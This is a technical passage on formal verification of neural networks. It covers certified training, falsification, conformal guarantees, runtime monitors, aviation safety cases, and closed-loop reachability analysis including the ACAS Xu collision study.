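Certified training nearly doubles the error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images at the smaller radius and makes it almost five times as high at the larger. Adversarial training accounts for only about a third of that loss of accuracy, and the rest comes from making robustness provable.

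Adversarially trained networks may even be more robust than networks trained for certification. In Mao and colleagues' tests with perturbations of up to 2/255, the adversarially trained network withstood strong attacks on 72% of the test pictures, compared with 68% for their MTL-IBP network. A stronger attack could still lower the 72%. The verifier couldn't certify the adversarially trained network on any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each, so Mao and colleagues put its certified accuracy at roughly zero. They could prove the MTL-IBP network robust on 64% of the pictures.

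The certified accuracies in the table are lower bounds, because an image counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time on it. Kaulen's benchmark uses six networks, the three in the table and a wider version of each. α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 images per network, with a 1,000-second limit per check, and 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out.

Nearly half of those timeouts came from the wider network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is 60.28%, compared with 66.04% for the standard network. If every unfinished check had ended in a proof, the wider network would have reached 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. The wider network may therefore be just as robust but harder to verify.

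These results are for small images and one family of networks. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma and colleagues' best certified accuracy was 13.30% at 1/255, with a standard accuracy of 22.73%. Unusual architectures can do better in some settings. De Palma and colleagues list one, SortNet, that reached 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about five points more than MTL-IBP.

### The 2026 re-examination

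Every method of certified training has settings that trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy. Researchers have usually tuned a new method to one point on that trade-off and compared it with one published point for each older method. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) instead compared methods across the whole range of trade-offs. For each method and dataset, they ran 300 automated trials and kept the settings that no other trial beat on both measures.

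The older methods performed better than their reputation suggested. CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that uses CROWN only for the last layer's bounds, improved its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by nearly 6% over the best published result. The newest methods were still ahead at small radii, and on TinyImageNet MTL-IBP gained about 2% on both measures. At 8/255, however, Kaulen and colleagues found that all four methods they compared, including plain interval training, performed about equally well, and they conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. Mao and colleagues report similar results at 8/255, where plain interval training certified 35.28% of images after careful tuning and MTL-IBP certified 35.41%.

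The re-examination also found that published results are too optimistic. Researchers commonly choose their settings by looking at the test pictures, which are supposed to stand in for unseen data. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments so that their figures would be comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with settings chosen on separate pictures, every method did worse. They set aside a fifth of the training pictures for this purpose, which may explain part of the drop if it left fewer to train on.

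They also question the value of very long verification runs. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced the verification time for the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208, without changing how the methods compared. They would prefer that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify rather than use more computing time for a few extra proofs.

### How networks that are easy to verify differ

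The formula for the interval radius may explain why certified networks lose accuracy. Every weight widens the interval, whatever its sign, and later layers multiply the width. Training can keep the intervals narrow by making weights smaller or by keeping neurons off throughout the region, since a neuron that stays off passes on no uncertainty. Either change can remove detail that helps the network distinguish similar images. Mao and colleagues found that certified networks have fewer active neurons, which fits this explanation. They also found that networks trained by different certified methods make many of the same mistakes.

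In principle, a network could be easy to verify without losing accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that any continuous function can be approximated as closely as one likes by a network whose robustness can be certified with intervals. The rewritten example network shows this on a small scale, since it computes the same function as the original and is much easier to bound. But the proof doesn't establish how large such a network must be, or whether training would produce it. So far, training has made networks easier to verify mainly by giving up accuracy.

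The differences aren't all harmful. Mao and colleagues report that certified training could improve performance on data unlike the training data. Whether it does probably depends on the property. Flood and colleagues tested their traffic classifiers on attacks from a different dataset, using the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A network with no special training scored 0.56. Training on their rules about real traffic raised the score to 0.91. Training for local robustness around each data point raised it only to 0.58, even though they verified that the network was locally robust.

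## Specifications in testing and certification

A specification is still useful when a full proof isn't feasible, because checking a single input and output against it takes almost no computing. Engineers use that check to search for counterexamples, to decide whether random tests pass, and to monitor a network in operation. These methods take less work than a proof, but they don't prove that the network meets the specification on every input it covers.

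### Searching for a counterexample

Falsification means searching for a counterexample without attempting a proof. One method is the gradient search that verifiers use, which requires computing how the output changes with the input. SobolBox instead uses sampling, which only requires running the program.

Whether sampling or gradient search works better depends mostly on the number of inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, SobolBox found counterexamples to 42 of the 47 false ACAS Xu properties by sampling, while SuperSimple found them for 38 by gradient search. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, few enough to sample densely, but an image has thousands. On the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, which SobolBox didn't enter, SuperSimple's gradient search found all 33 counterexamples that the winning tool found.

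SuperSimple's search found no counterexamples to nine false ACAS Xu properties, so failing to find one doesn't show that a property holds. Finding none after more restarts is stronger evidence, but nobody can attach a probability to it, because a gradient search doesn't choose its inputs at random.

Verifiers usually search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, because finding one settles the question at once, while trying to prove a false property can't succeed and may use up the whole time limit. The verifier NNV, for instance, starts with a fixed number of simulations and then tries increasingly exact and slower proof methods. This order can be changed. In an ACAS Xu example from MathWorks, α,β-CROWN makes a first proof attempt before it runs its attack, a counterexample search with 10,000 restarts. Starting with a proof makes sense for a network so small that the first attempt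 takes little time.

Engineers who want to retrain a network need more than one counterexample. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a tool called VERAPAK that collects as many as it can, spread evenly over the input region. Even when its developers set it to stop after the first successful round, it tended to return 20 to 50 counterexamples.

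### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, a programmer writes a general condition instead of individual test cases, and a tool generates random inputs and checks the condition on each. A specification's input condition determines which inputs the tool can generate, and its output condition determines whether each test passes, so nobody has to supply correct answers. To test monotonicity, the tool generates pairs of inputs and compares their outputs.

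The rarer the violations, the more likely random tests are to miss them. The network that roughly returns the larger of two numbers violated its specification on a little under 4% of the input square, so 100 random tests would miss the violations about 2% of the time. If the violations filled a millionth of the square, a million tests would miss them 37% of the time. As a rule of thumb, n random tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

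That rate applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. An image classifier can pass a million tests with random noise and still fail on an alteration that a gradient search finds in seconds, because such alterations make up a tiny share of the region.

Developers can also test verifiers this way. ACT runs sampled inputs through the network and checks that the values stay within the bounds it computed. Any value outside them exposes a bug in the verifier. This kind of check could have caught the pooling error that led α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to report false proofs.

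### Guarantees with a probability attached

Conformal prediction uses random tests to obtain a guarantee about the next one. Suppose engineers test a network on 999 copies of an image, each with random noise added. For each copy, they record the network's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the right one, so a positive number means an error. If they test one more copy with noise drawn the same way, each of the 1,000 results is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the new result is worse than all the earlier ones is at most 1 in 1,000. If the worst of the 999 was −2, the network will classify the next noisy image correctly with a probability of at least 99.9%.

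In general, after n runs, the k-th lowest result is an upper limit for the next one with a probability of at least

k/(n + 1).

The argument requires no assumptions about the network, so it works for networks of any size that engineers can run. NNV and its successor n2v both include a conformal method. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV's version scales better to large networks and inputs than its exact methods but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition credits NNV with 1,028 proved properties, but that total doesn't show whether any of them have only a probabilistic guarantee.

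The guarantee covers only the kind of noise the engineers sampled, so it doesn't cover an attacker who picks the worst input or a camera whose noise has changed since the tests. The probability is also an average over all the sets of 999 runs the engineers could have drawn. With an unlucky set, later runs will exceed the limit more often than the guarantee implies.

### Checking the condition in operation

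A runtime monitor is a small program that runs alongside the network and checks a condition on each input and output. For ACAS Xu property 1, it would check whether the distance and the two speeds meet their thresholds and, if they do, whether the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. A monitor can also check the input condition alone, which shows whether an existing proof applies to the current situation.

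Local robustness is much harder to monitor. It concerns all the inputs near the current one, so a single run can't confirm it. In operation, nobody has labelled the input with the right answer either. The monitor would have to run a verifier on the neighbourhood of every new input. Engineers can instead monitor whether an input resembles the training data, which is useful but is a different condition from robustness.

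When a monitor raises no alarm, this shows only that the current input and output met the condition. That may be enough if the system can do something safe when the alarm sounds. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk about work at Collins Aerospace, gives an example from aircraft collision avoidance. A neural network and a conventional backup program each plan a route around another aircraft. The monitor predicts where each route would lead and where the other aircraft will be, then selects one of the plans. The engineers tested this in scenarios that included a deliberately defective network. The arrangement moves much of the burden of proof from the network to the monitor and the backup, which are ordinary software.

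### The Collins bearing estimator

Collins Aerospace has followed one network from requirements to formal evidence. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical parts in aircraft, such as bearings, so that maintenance staff can replace them based on their condition instead of on a fixed schedule. Its inputs are 400 to 800 sensor readings taken over time. The company published three versions of the network, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, which Kirov and Rollini (2024) offer in *Benchmark* as a test problem for verifiers.

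The properties in the competition's version fall into three families:

- Robustness: between 2 and 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%, and the estimate must stay stable.
- Monotonicity: readings shift steadily in one direction by 5% to 20%, and the estimate must respond in the right direction.
- If-then: several properties of the kind described earlier, with ranges of different widths.

Robustness and monotonicity are global requirements because they should hold for a bearing in any condition. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replace each global property with many local ones, centred on the points of the test dataset. They leave determining how much this substitution misses to later work. Even if every local property holds, the proofs may not cover a bearing whose readings lie between the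 test points.

To decide the local properties, they combined falsification by simulation with abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes the bounding techniques described earlier. The 2026 competition shows why the combination helps. Seven tools decided all 62 questions about these networks, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17. The verifier CORA proved all 45 but received no credit for counterexamples, while SobolBox found all 17 counterexamples but reported only one property as true, so the two tools together would have decided every question.

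The seven leading tools resolved every question, probably because most questions vary only a few readings at once. Collins chose a range of difficulties for the benchmark, and a working sensor may never be wrong by 40%, so the 17 counterexamples don't show that the estimator is unsafe. An engineer given such a counterexample has to decide whether to retrain the network, narrow the specification if the readings can't occur, or accept the limitation and monitor for it. The competition records only the tools' verdicts, not these decisions.

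### The satellite fault classifier

In a second case, from the space sector, the network is only one part of a program. Satellites turn by spinning heavy wheels, and the friction in a wheel's bearings changes before the wheel fails. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at Thales and researchers at KTH in Stockholm checked a classifier that looks for four kinds of fault, A to D, each with three levels of urgency.

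The classifier starts with ordinary Python code, which estimates the friction from measurements of the wheel and uses two histograms to summarise how it changes. Two neural networks then use the histograms to recognise faults C and D. Each network has only one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons, and this small size let the verifier Marabou decide every query about them.

The requirement, however, concerned noise in the measurements, and Marabou couldn't analyse the Python code that turns measurements into histograms. Longuet and colleagues therefore used sampling: they added noise to a series of measurements ten times, computed the ten histograms, and took the lowest and highest value of each bar. Marabou then checked whether the network gave the same answer for every histogram within those limits.

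The resulting proofs are exact for the network, but the noise limits they rely on are approximate. An eleventh noisy series has up to a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the range for any one bar, by the counting argument behind conformal prediction. The limits also let every bar vary independently, so a counterexample may be a histogram that no real measurements could produce. Longuet and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but they kept ten runs because they found that using 100 widened the limits by only about 2% and took roughly nine times as much computing. The extra computing seems worthwhile for a satellite that nobody can repair.

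Marabou still found weaknesses that the test data had not revealed. In validation, the classifier correctly identified every series with the mildest form of fault C. But for one such series, with noise of only 0.5% of the signal's strength, Marabou found a histogram within the limits that the network assigned to the next level of urgency. Changing the scale of the measurements by more than 2% strongly affected the classification. Losing up to half the measurements did little harm to most classes.

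Longuet and colleagues used the counterexamples to map where the networks become unreliable. They also sorted the counterexamples by consequence, since reporting the wrong urgency matters less than missing a fault. The networks did better under every kind of disturbance when judged only on whether they detected a fault. Under strong Poisson noise, though, Marabou could find a missed fault for up to 100% of the faulty series.

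They then looked for larger regions in which the answer is guaranteed. For three of the four possible answers about fault C, they found simple conditions on the histogram under which Marabou proved the network's answer correct. The conditions for the mildest form left out 11% of the known examples. They found no such conditions for the middle level of fault C or for any level of fault D. The complete program, from raw measurements to final answer, remains unverified.

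Falsification could help here, because a sampling tool can run the Python code and the network together. It would not prove that the system meets its specification, but every counterexample would be a real series of measurements.

### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins used the bearing estimator as the example in their ForMuLA project, which reported in April 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* says that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended, which all relate to key certification objectives in the agency's guidance for machine learning. It also concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models, and it does not recommend a particular tool.

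EASA also managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, which started in May 2022 and looked for concrete ways to meet the same guidance. Its final report covers robustness, whether training data are representative, and whether a model will work on new data. The project's three test cases were ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control, and visual inspection of aircraft.

The aviation industry is writing its own standard, ARP6983/ED-324, through a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. Longuet and colleagues still called it "ongoing work" in 2025. Cofer's outline of a 2023 draft has four stages: train the model, verify it, turn it into ordinary software, and verify that software on the hardware that will run it. Part of an episode of *AI in Aviation*, EUROCAE's video series about the standard, covers formal methods. Outside aviation,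 the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out a methodology for assessing the robustness of neural networks with formal methods.

*Robustness* has a different meaning in Cofer's outline than in verification research. The outline uses *stability* to mean that small changes to an input don't cause large changes in the output, which is close to what verification researchers call local robustness. It uses *robustness* to refer to inputs near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for. A proof of local robustness would therefore count as evidence of stability but might not help meet the robustness requirement.

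Cofer expects two kinds of network to reach aircraft first. The first kind would have only minor effects if it failed, so regulators could accept ordinary testing that treats it as a black box. The second kind could fail with serious effects, so it would need a small number of well-defined numerical inputs, and its developers would have to justify the claim that it has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense test data. The second kind includes ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but excludes networks that interpret camera images, even though neural networks are most useful for perception.

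### Formal results in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks one broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. NASA (2024) has collected the kinds of evidence that engineers need for learned components in aircraft. For an estimator like the one from Collins, part of the argument might look like this:

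| Claim | Main evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The requirements match what maintenance staff need | Expert review |
| The data represent bearings in service | Statistics and expert review |
| The estimates are accurate for new bearings | Test data |
| Small sensor errors barely change the estimate | Formal proofs |
| The installed program behaves like the verified network | Tests on the final hardware |
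| Staff learn when readings leave the verified range | Runtime monitor |

The formal proofs directly support only one of these claims, and they depend on several others. An expert has to decide how large a "small" sensor error is. The proofs cover regions around points in the test data, so if the data leave out a type of bearing, the proofs do too. Anyone relying on the proofs also has to argue that the verifier is sound.

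A counterexample matters even when average accuracy on test data is high, because it may be the very situation in which an error is dangerous. A proof of robustness also doesn't make up for poor accuracy.

Cofer reports on the use of Marabou, a verification tool, to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The analysis confirmed that the network always turns the aircraft away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also showed that the network does not turn the aircraft away from an approaching one at the minimum distance. Both results belong in the safety case, and the second result calls for a change to the network, a restriction on its use or a backup that takes over in that situation.

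## From a verified network to a verified system

A proof that a collision-avoidance network commands a turn covers a single decision. Whether the aircraft then avoids a collision depends on how sharply it turns, where the other aircraft goes and what the network commands a second later. To prove that the whole system is safe, engineers have to analyse the network together with the machine it controls.

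### The closed loop

A sensor measures the state of the system, such as the position and speed of a car, and the network turns the measurement into a command. The command and the laws of motion determine the next state, which the sensor measures in turn. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write one pass through this closed loop as

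next state = s + (F(s) + B·u(h(s, ξ)) + ε)·δ.

The current state is s, and h(s, ξ) is what the sensor returns in that state under conditions ξ, such as the lighting. The network u turns this reading into a command, and B describes how the command acts on the machine. F(s) is the motion without any command, ε is a disturbance such as wind, and δ is the length of the time step. Everything except u belongs to the *environment model*, the mathematical description of the world that a proof about the whole system assumes. The proof must show that no sequence of steps enters an unsafe state, and often that every sequence reaches a goal.

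A property of a network can hold for every input, and the system the network controls can still fail. Suppose a car must stay within 1 metre of the middle of a track. Its position is x, and each second the network's command f(x) moves it sideways to x + f(x). A network that computes f(x) = −2.5x always steers towards the middle, and a verifier could prove this for every x. But it steers too hard, so a car that starts at 0.4 moves to −0.6, then to 0.9, then to −1.35, which is off the track. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) argue in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that proofs about a network's inputs and outputs can't justify the safety of a control system, because they leave out the physical feedback.

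### Reachability analysis

Now take a gentler network, f(x) = −0.5x, which two ReLU neurons can compute as 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x). Add a wind w that moves the car by up to 0.25 metres a second in either direction. The next position is

x + f(x) + w = 0.5x + w.

If the car starts anywhere between −1 and 1, it will be between −0.75 and 0.75 after one second and between −0.625 and 0.625 after two. Reachability analysis computes the set of possible states at each step and checks that none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

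For most real systems the exact sets are too complicated to compute, so tools enclose them in larger, simpler ones, which can grow quickly. Suppose a tool bounds the network's command separately, between −0.5 and 0.5, and adds this range to the car's position. It then gets limits of ±1.75 metres after one step, ±2.875 after two and about ±86 after ten, although the car never leaves the track. The same error loosens interval bounds inside a network. Here, the calculation combines a car at x = 1 with a command of +0.5, which the network only gives at x = −1. Each step then starts from the previous step's overestimate.

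Tools limit this growth by keeping formulas in x instead of plain ranges, by splitting the starting states into smaller groups, or by analysing several steps at once. In *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the same researchers extend the linear bounds of network verifiers to the equations of motion, so branch and bound can split neurons and states in a single search. They still call scalability "the central obstacle".

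Because the errors compound, reachability analysis normally covers a limited time. But as Teuber and colleagues point out, the safety of a cruise control shouldn't depend on the length of the trip. In the example of the car on the track, a short proof could miss a failure. If the wind could move the car by 0.6 metres a second, a car starting in the middle would be at most 0.6 metres out after one second and 0.9 metres out after two. A two-second proof would therefore succeed, even though the car could be 1.05 metres out in the third second.

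### Certificates for unlimited time

The alternative is to prove an invariance property of the kind described earlier, which requires a set of safe states that the system can't leave (a forward-invariant set). With the original wind of 0.25, the whole track from −1 to 1 is such a set. Wherever the car is on the track, its next position is at most

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75

metres from the middle, so it is still on the track. The same calculation applies to every later step, so checking one step for every state in the set covers unlimited time.

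The range from −0.4 to 0.4 is not invariant, because a car at 0.4 can move to 0.45. This makes the range unsuitable for proving safety, but it doesn't make the car unsafe. With a wind of 0.6, no set within the track is invariant, because the wind can push the car off the track from any starting position.

In more complicated systems, researchers usually describe the set with a function b that is at least zero inside it and negative outside. This function is a *barrier certificate* if it meets three conditions, which *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) sets out for systems in continuous time. For a system that moves in steps, they are:

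- b(s) ≥ 0 for every starting state s;
- b(s) < 0 for every unsafe state s;
- if b(s) ≥ 0, then b ≥ 0 in every state that can follow s.

For the car, b(x) = 1 − |x| meets all three.

One way to prove that a system settles at its target is to find a *Lyapunov function* V, which must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For the car without wind, V(x) = |x| works because each step halves it. With wind, the next value is at most 0.5|x| + 0.25, which is smaller than |x| only while |x| is above 0.5. The proof then shows that the car gets arbitrarily close to the middle metre of the track, but not that it reaches the exact middle.

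When a system has many dimensions, nobody can guess a suitable function, so researchers train a second network, called a neural certificate, to serve as b or V. They usually verify it, retrain it on any counterexamples, and repeat, as they do with other networks. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loop by computing the training loss over whole sets of states, so that a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid.

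An argument about the system can also show what the network has to do. The crosswind example from Vehicle required −1.25 < y + 2p − q < 1.25 for the network's output y and the current and previous sensor readings, p and q. Daggitt and colleagues assume that the road extends 3 metres to either side of the middle and that the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. Left alone, the car would repeat its last sideways movement, which would take it from x to 2x − x_previous. The network's output and the change in the wind add to this. Replacing the true positions with sensor readings, which can be off by 0.25 metres, introduces an error of up to 0.5 metres from 2p and 0.25 from q. In the worst case, the car ends up just under

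1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3

metres from the middle, so it stays on the road. The limit of 1.25 is simply what remains for the network after the wind and the sensor have used up their share.

Teuber and colleagues generalise this approach. They start from a control envelope, a rule that allows a range of commands in each state and has already been proved to keep the system safe for unlimited time. A network verifier then has to show only that the envelope allows the network's command in every state of the invariant set. The network can choose among the allowed commands based on other criteria, such as passenger comfort.

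### The 2026 ARCH competition

An annual competition at the ARCH workshop tests tools on complete control systems. In 2026 it had 12 benchmarks and four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results, of which this is a selection:

| Benchmark | Time covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 seconds | All four tools proved it safe |
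| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 5 seconds | Two tools proved it, one could not decide |
| Airplane | 2 seconds | Three tools found a violation |
| Cart balancing a pole | 10 seconds | One tool proved it, for a reduced set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 seconds | No tool decided it |

The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, which makes them far smaller than the image classifiers that verifiers handle in isolation. The starting states often cover a small region too. In the cruise control benchmark, each car's starting speed varies by only 0.2. CORA proved the pole-balancing property only after shrinking the starting region to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves about 2.6% of its volume. JuliaReach could decide the quadrotor property only for a starting region a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions.

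For spacecraft docking, the simulations looked stable but CORA's enclosures "exploded", as in the example of the car on the track. Training a controller differently can make it easier to verify, as it can for a single network. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot's ordinary navigation controller, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

Two of the other benchmarks show how much a verdict can depend on the environment model. On a pendulum, three tools that modeled the network as updating its command at fixed intervals proved the property. Immrax modeled continuous updates and found a violation. The other benchmark is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe if the pilot always responds with the middle of the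 permitted accelerations. For the same networks and encounter, both found a near collision if the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration.

### A collision that ACAS Xu caused

Researchers proved properties of the individual ACAS Xu networks for five years before anyone tested the whole system over its full operating range. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the 45 networks together prevent collisions. They assumed ideal conditions: perfect sensors, a drone that follows every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Each encounter begins with the aircraft just outside the system's range of 60,760 feet and counts as a near collision if they come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.

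Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advisory and whether the altitude difference was changing. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to see whether they would have issued the advisory that led there. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the search reached a valid starting state. To keep the number of states finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. When the search found a collision, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

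Bak and Tran had expected to produce a proof, but the search usually found a collision within a minute. In one encounter, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the drone flies at 114. The drone is already to one side of the intruder's path and moving away from it. Based on the positions and speeds they list, the intruder would have passed about 4,250 feet away if the drone had kept its course. Instead, the system commands a right turn and keeps the drone turning for almost a minute, until the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

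Existing proofs did not rule this out, partly because they cover other situations. ACAS Xu properties 1 and 3, for example, apply only to a drone flying faster than 950 feet per second. Kaulen and colleagues note that six of the ten standard properties each apply to only one network. Proofs covering more situations would still not have been enough. It is hard to say which of the 54 right-turn advisories was the mistake, since a slight right turn looks harmless when an aircraft is 10 miles behind. Each advisory also determines which network runs next, and no property of a single network describes that sequence.

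Other collisions have different causes. In one, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the drone is too slow to get out of the way. The range is too short, and Bak and Tran suggest extending it and retraining the networks. In another, a weak left turn switches to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, when the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

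Random simulation could have found some of these cases, but not reliably. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, as many as in the original evaluation, and found an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft flew at the same altitude. When the altitude difference was changing, they found about seven in 150 million encounters. None of the simulated collisions involved an intruder slower than 927 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

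The backward search also produced a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. This proof applies to a system that rounds its inputs to the grid and checks for collisions once a second, not to the original networks. A manufacturer could make it apply by building the rounding into the product. The network would then behave like a large look-up table, though it would still need far less memory than the original tables.

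The networks were an early prototype, so the study doesn't show that the operational ACAS Xu is unsafe. It also doesn't show that a drone would be safer without the networks, since a system can prevent many collisions and still cause a few. A closed-loop search can find those few, which can't be picked out from average risk figures.

### When the sensor is a camera

The ACAS Xu networks receive five numbers that follow directly from the positions of the aircraft, but a network that steers by camera receives an image, and no equation describes every image of a runway that the camera could capture. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaced the camera with a network that generates images. Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*, led the Stanford team.

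Their case is a small aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second. A network receives images from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The steering angle is then calculated as −0.74p − 0.44θ. The team trained a generative adversarial network on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its generator takes p, θ and two extra numbers, called latent variables, that represent other variation in the images, such as where the dashes of the centre line appear. Joining the generator to the first network gives one network with four inputs, few enough for existing verifiers to handle.

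The team divided the aircraft's possible states into 16,384 cells, computed the range of steering commands in each, and tracked which cells the aircraft could reach over time. They proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees moves to a region near the centre line within 16 seconds. The set of reachable cells then stops changing, so it is forward-invariant, meaning that the aircraft stays within it.

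Write g(s, z) for the image that the generator produces in state s with latent variables z. For the proof to apply to the real aircraft, its motion has to follow the team's equations, and this has to be true of the camera:

for every state s and all conditions ξ, h(s, ξ) = g(s, z) for some permitted z.

The generator must be able to produce every image the camera can take at the same position and heading. The team trained it on one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and left other weather and times of day to future work. They also reduced the range of z from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced unrealistic images near the limits. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the team also reduced the original colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey images of 8 by 16 pixels for the network.

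Taken literally, the assumption almost certainly fails even for the training images. The team acknowledges that the generator is unlikely to reproduce any of them exactly, so it measures how far each one is from the nearest generated image. But the proof uses only the range of steering commands in each cell, so it still holds if the command for a real image falls within that range. The team found that the network's estimates were similar for real and generated images, which makes this condition plausible but does not prove it.

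Another weakness is that the latent variables have no physical meaning, so nobody can say what conditions a range of ±0.8 covers. Akinwande and colleagues instead train a generator whose latent variables are physical quantities, so the proof covers a stated range of conditions. They use it for a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, dividing the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Using 550 hours of GPU time, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498. They have yet to analyze most of the rest. Many of the collisions were unavoidable, because nearly a third of the starting states leave too little room for any controller to stop with the braking power in the model.

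The generator built by Akinwande and colleagues reproduces unseen frames more accurately than earlier generators, but those frames also come from a simulator. The researchers state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". They also had to replace the benchmark's original image-reading network with a simpler type that is easier to verify.

### Testing and monitoring the environment model

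A simulator test relies on an environment model, as a proof does, but often nobody has listed the model's assumptions. A proof requires engineers to state these assumptions, which they can then test. In the crosswind example, they can measure how quickly the wind changes on a real road and compare the car's sensor with a more accurate one. They can also calculate the effect of a wrong assumption. If the sensor could be off by 0.5 metres instead of 0.25, sensor errors would take up 1.5 of the 3 metres, and the network's limit would shrink from 1.25 to 0.5. A verifier could check straight away whether the existing network meets the stricter limit.

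Engineers can also monitor the assumptions while the system runs. Teuber and colleagues use ModelPlex, which derives a formula from the proof about the system to check whether the proof allows each command. A similar monitor can check whether each new position is within the range that the environment model predicts, and switch to a backup if the position falls outside it.

Such a monitor detects an unexpected gust only after it has moved the car, which may be too late near the edge of the road. Engineers therefore need to prove safety for stronger winds than they expect. Cameras are harder to monitor, because checking an image against the generator requires the aircraft's true position, which the camera is meant to estimate. But during trials, engineers can fit a more accurate positioning system and check whether the steering commands stay within the ranges that the proof used.

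## Why a proved region may not cover the inputs a system meets

A proof about a classifier needs no model of the surroundings, but it applies only to inputs inside the region that the specification describes. In use, the classifier may rarely or never receive one of them. People often run together three claims about such a network, here one that recognises traffic signs:

- It is stable near known examples, so slight changes to particular photographs don't change its answers.
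- It is accurate on new examples from the same source, such as further photographs of German signs like those it was trained on.
- It is accurate when conditions change, for instance in fog, with a different camera or in another country.

A proof of local robustness shows only that a network's output is stable near a particular input. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark whose designers trained small networks on photographs of German traffic signs. One network classified 96% of the German test photographs correctly, but only 88% of Belgian ones and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the designers had removed from those two sets every type of sign that the German set lacked. The benchmark's robustness properties concern only three German photographs per network, so proving them all would not show how well a network classifies Belgian or Chinese signs.

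### How little of the input space the boxes cover

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of pictures with 784 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. Local robustness at a radius of 0.05 covers a box around a picture whose sides are at most 0.1 long. If pictures had only two pixels, one box would fill 1% of the possible inputs, and 100 boxes could cover them all. With 784 pixels, a box fills at most

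0.1⁷⁸⁴ = 10⁻⁷⁸⁴

of the space. Boxes around all 60,000 training pictures together fill less than 10⁻⁷⁷⁹ of it.

Almost all of that space is meaningless noise, though, so coverage should be judged by how many real digits fall inside the boxes. Very few can, because all 784 pixels have to be within the limit at once. If each pixel independently had a 99% chance of being close enough, a new picture would have a 0.99⁷⁸⁴ chance, or about 0.04%, of falling inside a given box. Real pixels aren't independent, but shifting a pen stroke one pixel to the left can turn a black pixel white, which is a change of up to 1.

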